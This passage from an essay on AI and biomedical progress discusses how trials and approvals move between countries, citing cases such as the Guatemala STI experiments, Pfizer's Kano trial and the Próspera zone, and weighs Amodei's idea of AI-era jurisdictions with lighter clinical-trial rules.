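Countries can also control what leaves their territory. After John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, promoted three-person IVF to older women, the FDA told him to stop. It said that creating the embryos for such research and exporting them both broke its rules, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*. The European Union similarly requires researchers who use its grants for work outside the EU to show that at least one member country would have allowed it. The policy is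 meant to prevent "ethics dumping", the export of research that would be unacceptable at home.

Each of these checks works only on people who need something from the country that imposes it. A self-funded company that uses local embryos, serves paying visitors and publishes nothing would escape most of them. It would still be subject to its host country's criminal law, as He Jiankui was.

### Moving approval and moving consent

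Arbitrage over approval means moving a trial or sale to a country whose officials require less beforehand. A healthy Australian asked to join a trial can hear the same explanation as an American volunteer and refuse just as freely. The main difference is that fewer officials have checked the evidence beforehand, so the ethics committee has to do more of that work.

Arbitrage over consent means moving an experiment to a place where researchers can use people who do not understand it or cannot safely refuse. Between 1946 and 1948, American government doctors deliberately exposed more than 1,300 prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers in Guatemala to sexually transmitted infections without their consent. The United States apologised in 2010.

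The line is less clear when researchers have formal approval and say they obtained consent. In 1996 Pfizer tested an antibiotic, trovafloxacin, on children in Kano, Nigeria, during a meningitis epidemic. Half of the roughly 200 children in the trial received trovafloxacin, and five of them died. The other half received an established drug, and six died. Families said that nobody had told them the treatment was an experiment or that a charity was offering standard treatment at the same hospital. Pfizer denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2009 to a $75 million settlement with Kano state. That year an American appeals court let the families' lawsuit proceed, holding that international law forbids experiments on people without their consent.

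That ruling makes the consent requirement apply more widely than any country's drug approval rules. Countries disagree about how much evidence regulators should require, but almost none claim the right to let foreign companies experiment on unwilling people. Exploitation usually happens because officials fail to enforce existing rules, or because sick people have no other way to see a doctor, in which case a signed consent form does not show that they had a real choice.

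More trials could increase this risk. If AI produces ten times as many drugs, companies will need many more volunteers, and they may find them most easily where ordinary care is worst. Regulators could counter this by asking what treatment the volunteers would have received if they had refused, as well as whether they signed a consent form.

### Amodei's new jurisdictions

Amodei suggests that AI might help to create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy for clinical trials, but only "within ethical limits". Developers could then run trials where approval is easier to get. Teslo disputes Amodei's forecast for trials, but Teslo's claim that a lack of intelligence is rarely the most serious barrier to progress supports this proposal. If institutions are the main obstacle, changing them could achieve more than designing better molecules.

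Moving to a jurisdiction with faster decisions would save a limited amount of time. In the earlier example, a drug needed three rounds of testing and took 126 months, including 18 months for decisions. A jurisdiction that decided instantly would cut the total by 14 per cent. It would save far more time if it let investigators replace the three rounds with one, but that would change the evidence as well as the approval process, and regulators elsewhere might not accept the result.

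A new jurisdiction also needs patients. A small zone could host a safety trial with 30 visitors, but a vaccine trial with 30,000 people would have to recruit in other countries, whose rules would then apply. The zone needs a stable host country too. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that zones like Próspera were unconstitutional. Próspera has continued to operate and disputes the effect of the ruling, but a company planning ten years of follow-up would have reason to doubt that the zone will last that long.

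An established country that simplifies its rules, as Australia has, seems a better model than a new city. Such a country already has hospitals, ethics committees, courts and millions of potential volunteers, and regulators elsewhere have experience with its data.

### Which human stages can move

Moving to places with looser rules weakens public authority most over early research, because developers need only one willing government. It weakens authority over sales much less, since each government controls its own market.

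A trial moved elsewhere still needs human subjects. Investigators gain more people to recruit from, which raises throughput, but each volunteer's body takes just as long to respond. The largest markets still require that trial subjects consent before a product can be sold there, though the quality of that consent may suffer. Willing users can travel to get a product, as patients do for fertility treatment, but this does not affect people who refuse it at home.

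Some public decisions cannot move to another country. A state cannot send a defendant abroad for sentencing by software, and voters cannot hold their election under another country's rules. But companies can already agree in a contract where and under what rules to settle private disputes. If one country recognised rulings by an AI arbitrator, businesses could start using it there while criminal courts everywhere kept human judges. The winner might still have to persuade a human judge to enforce a ruling against property in another country.
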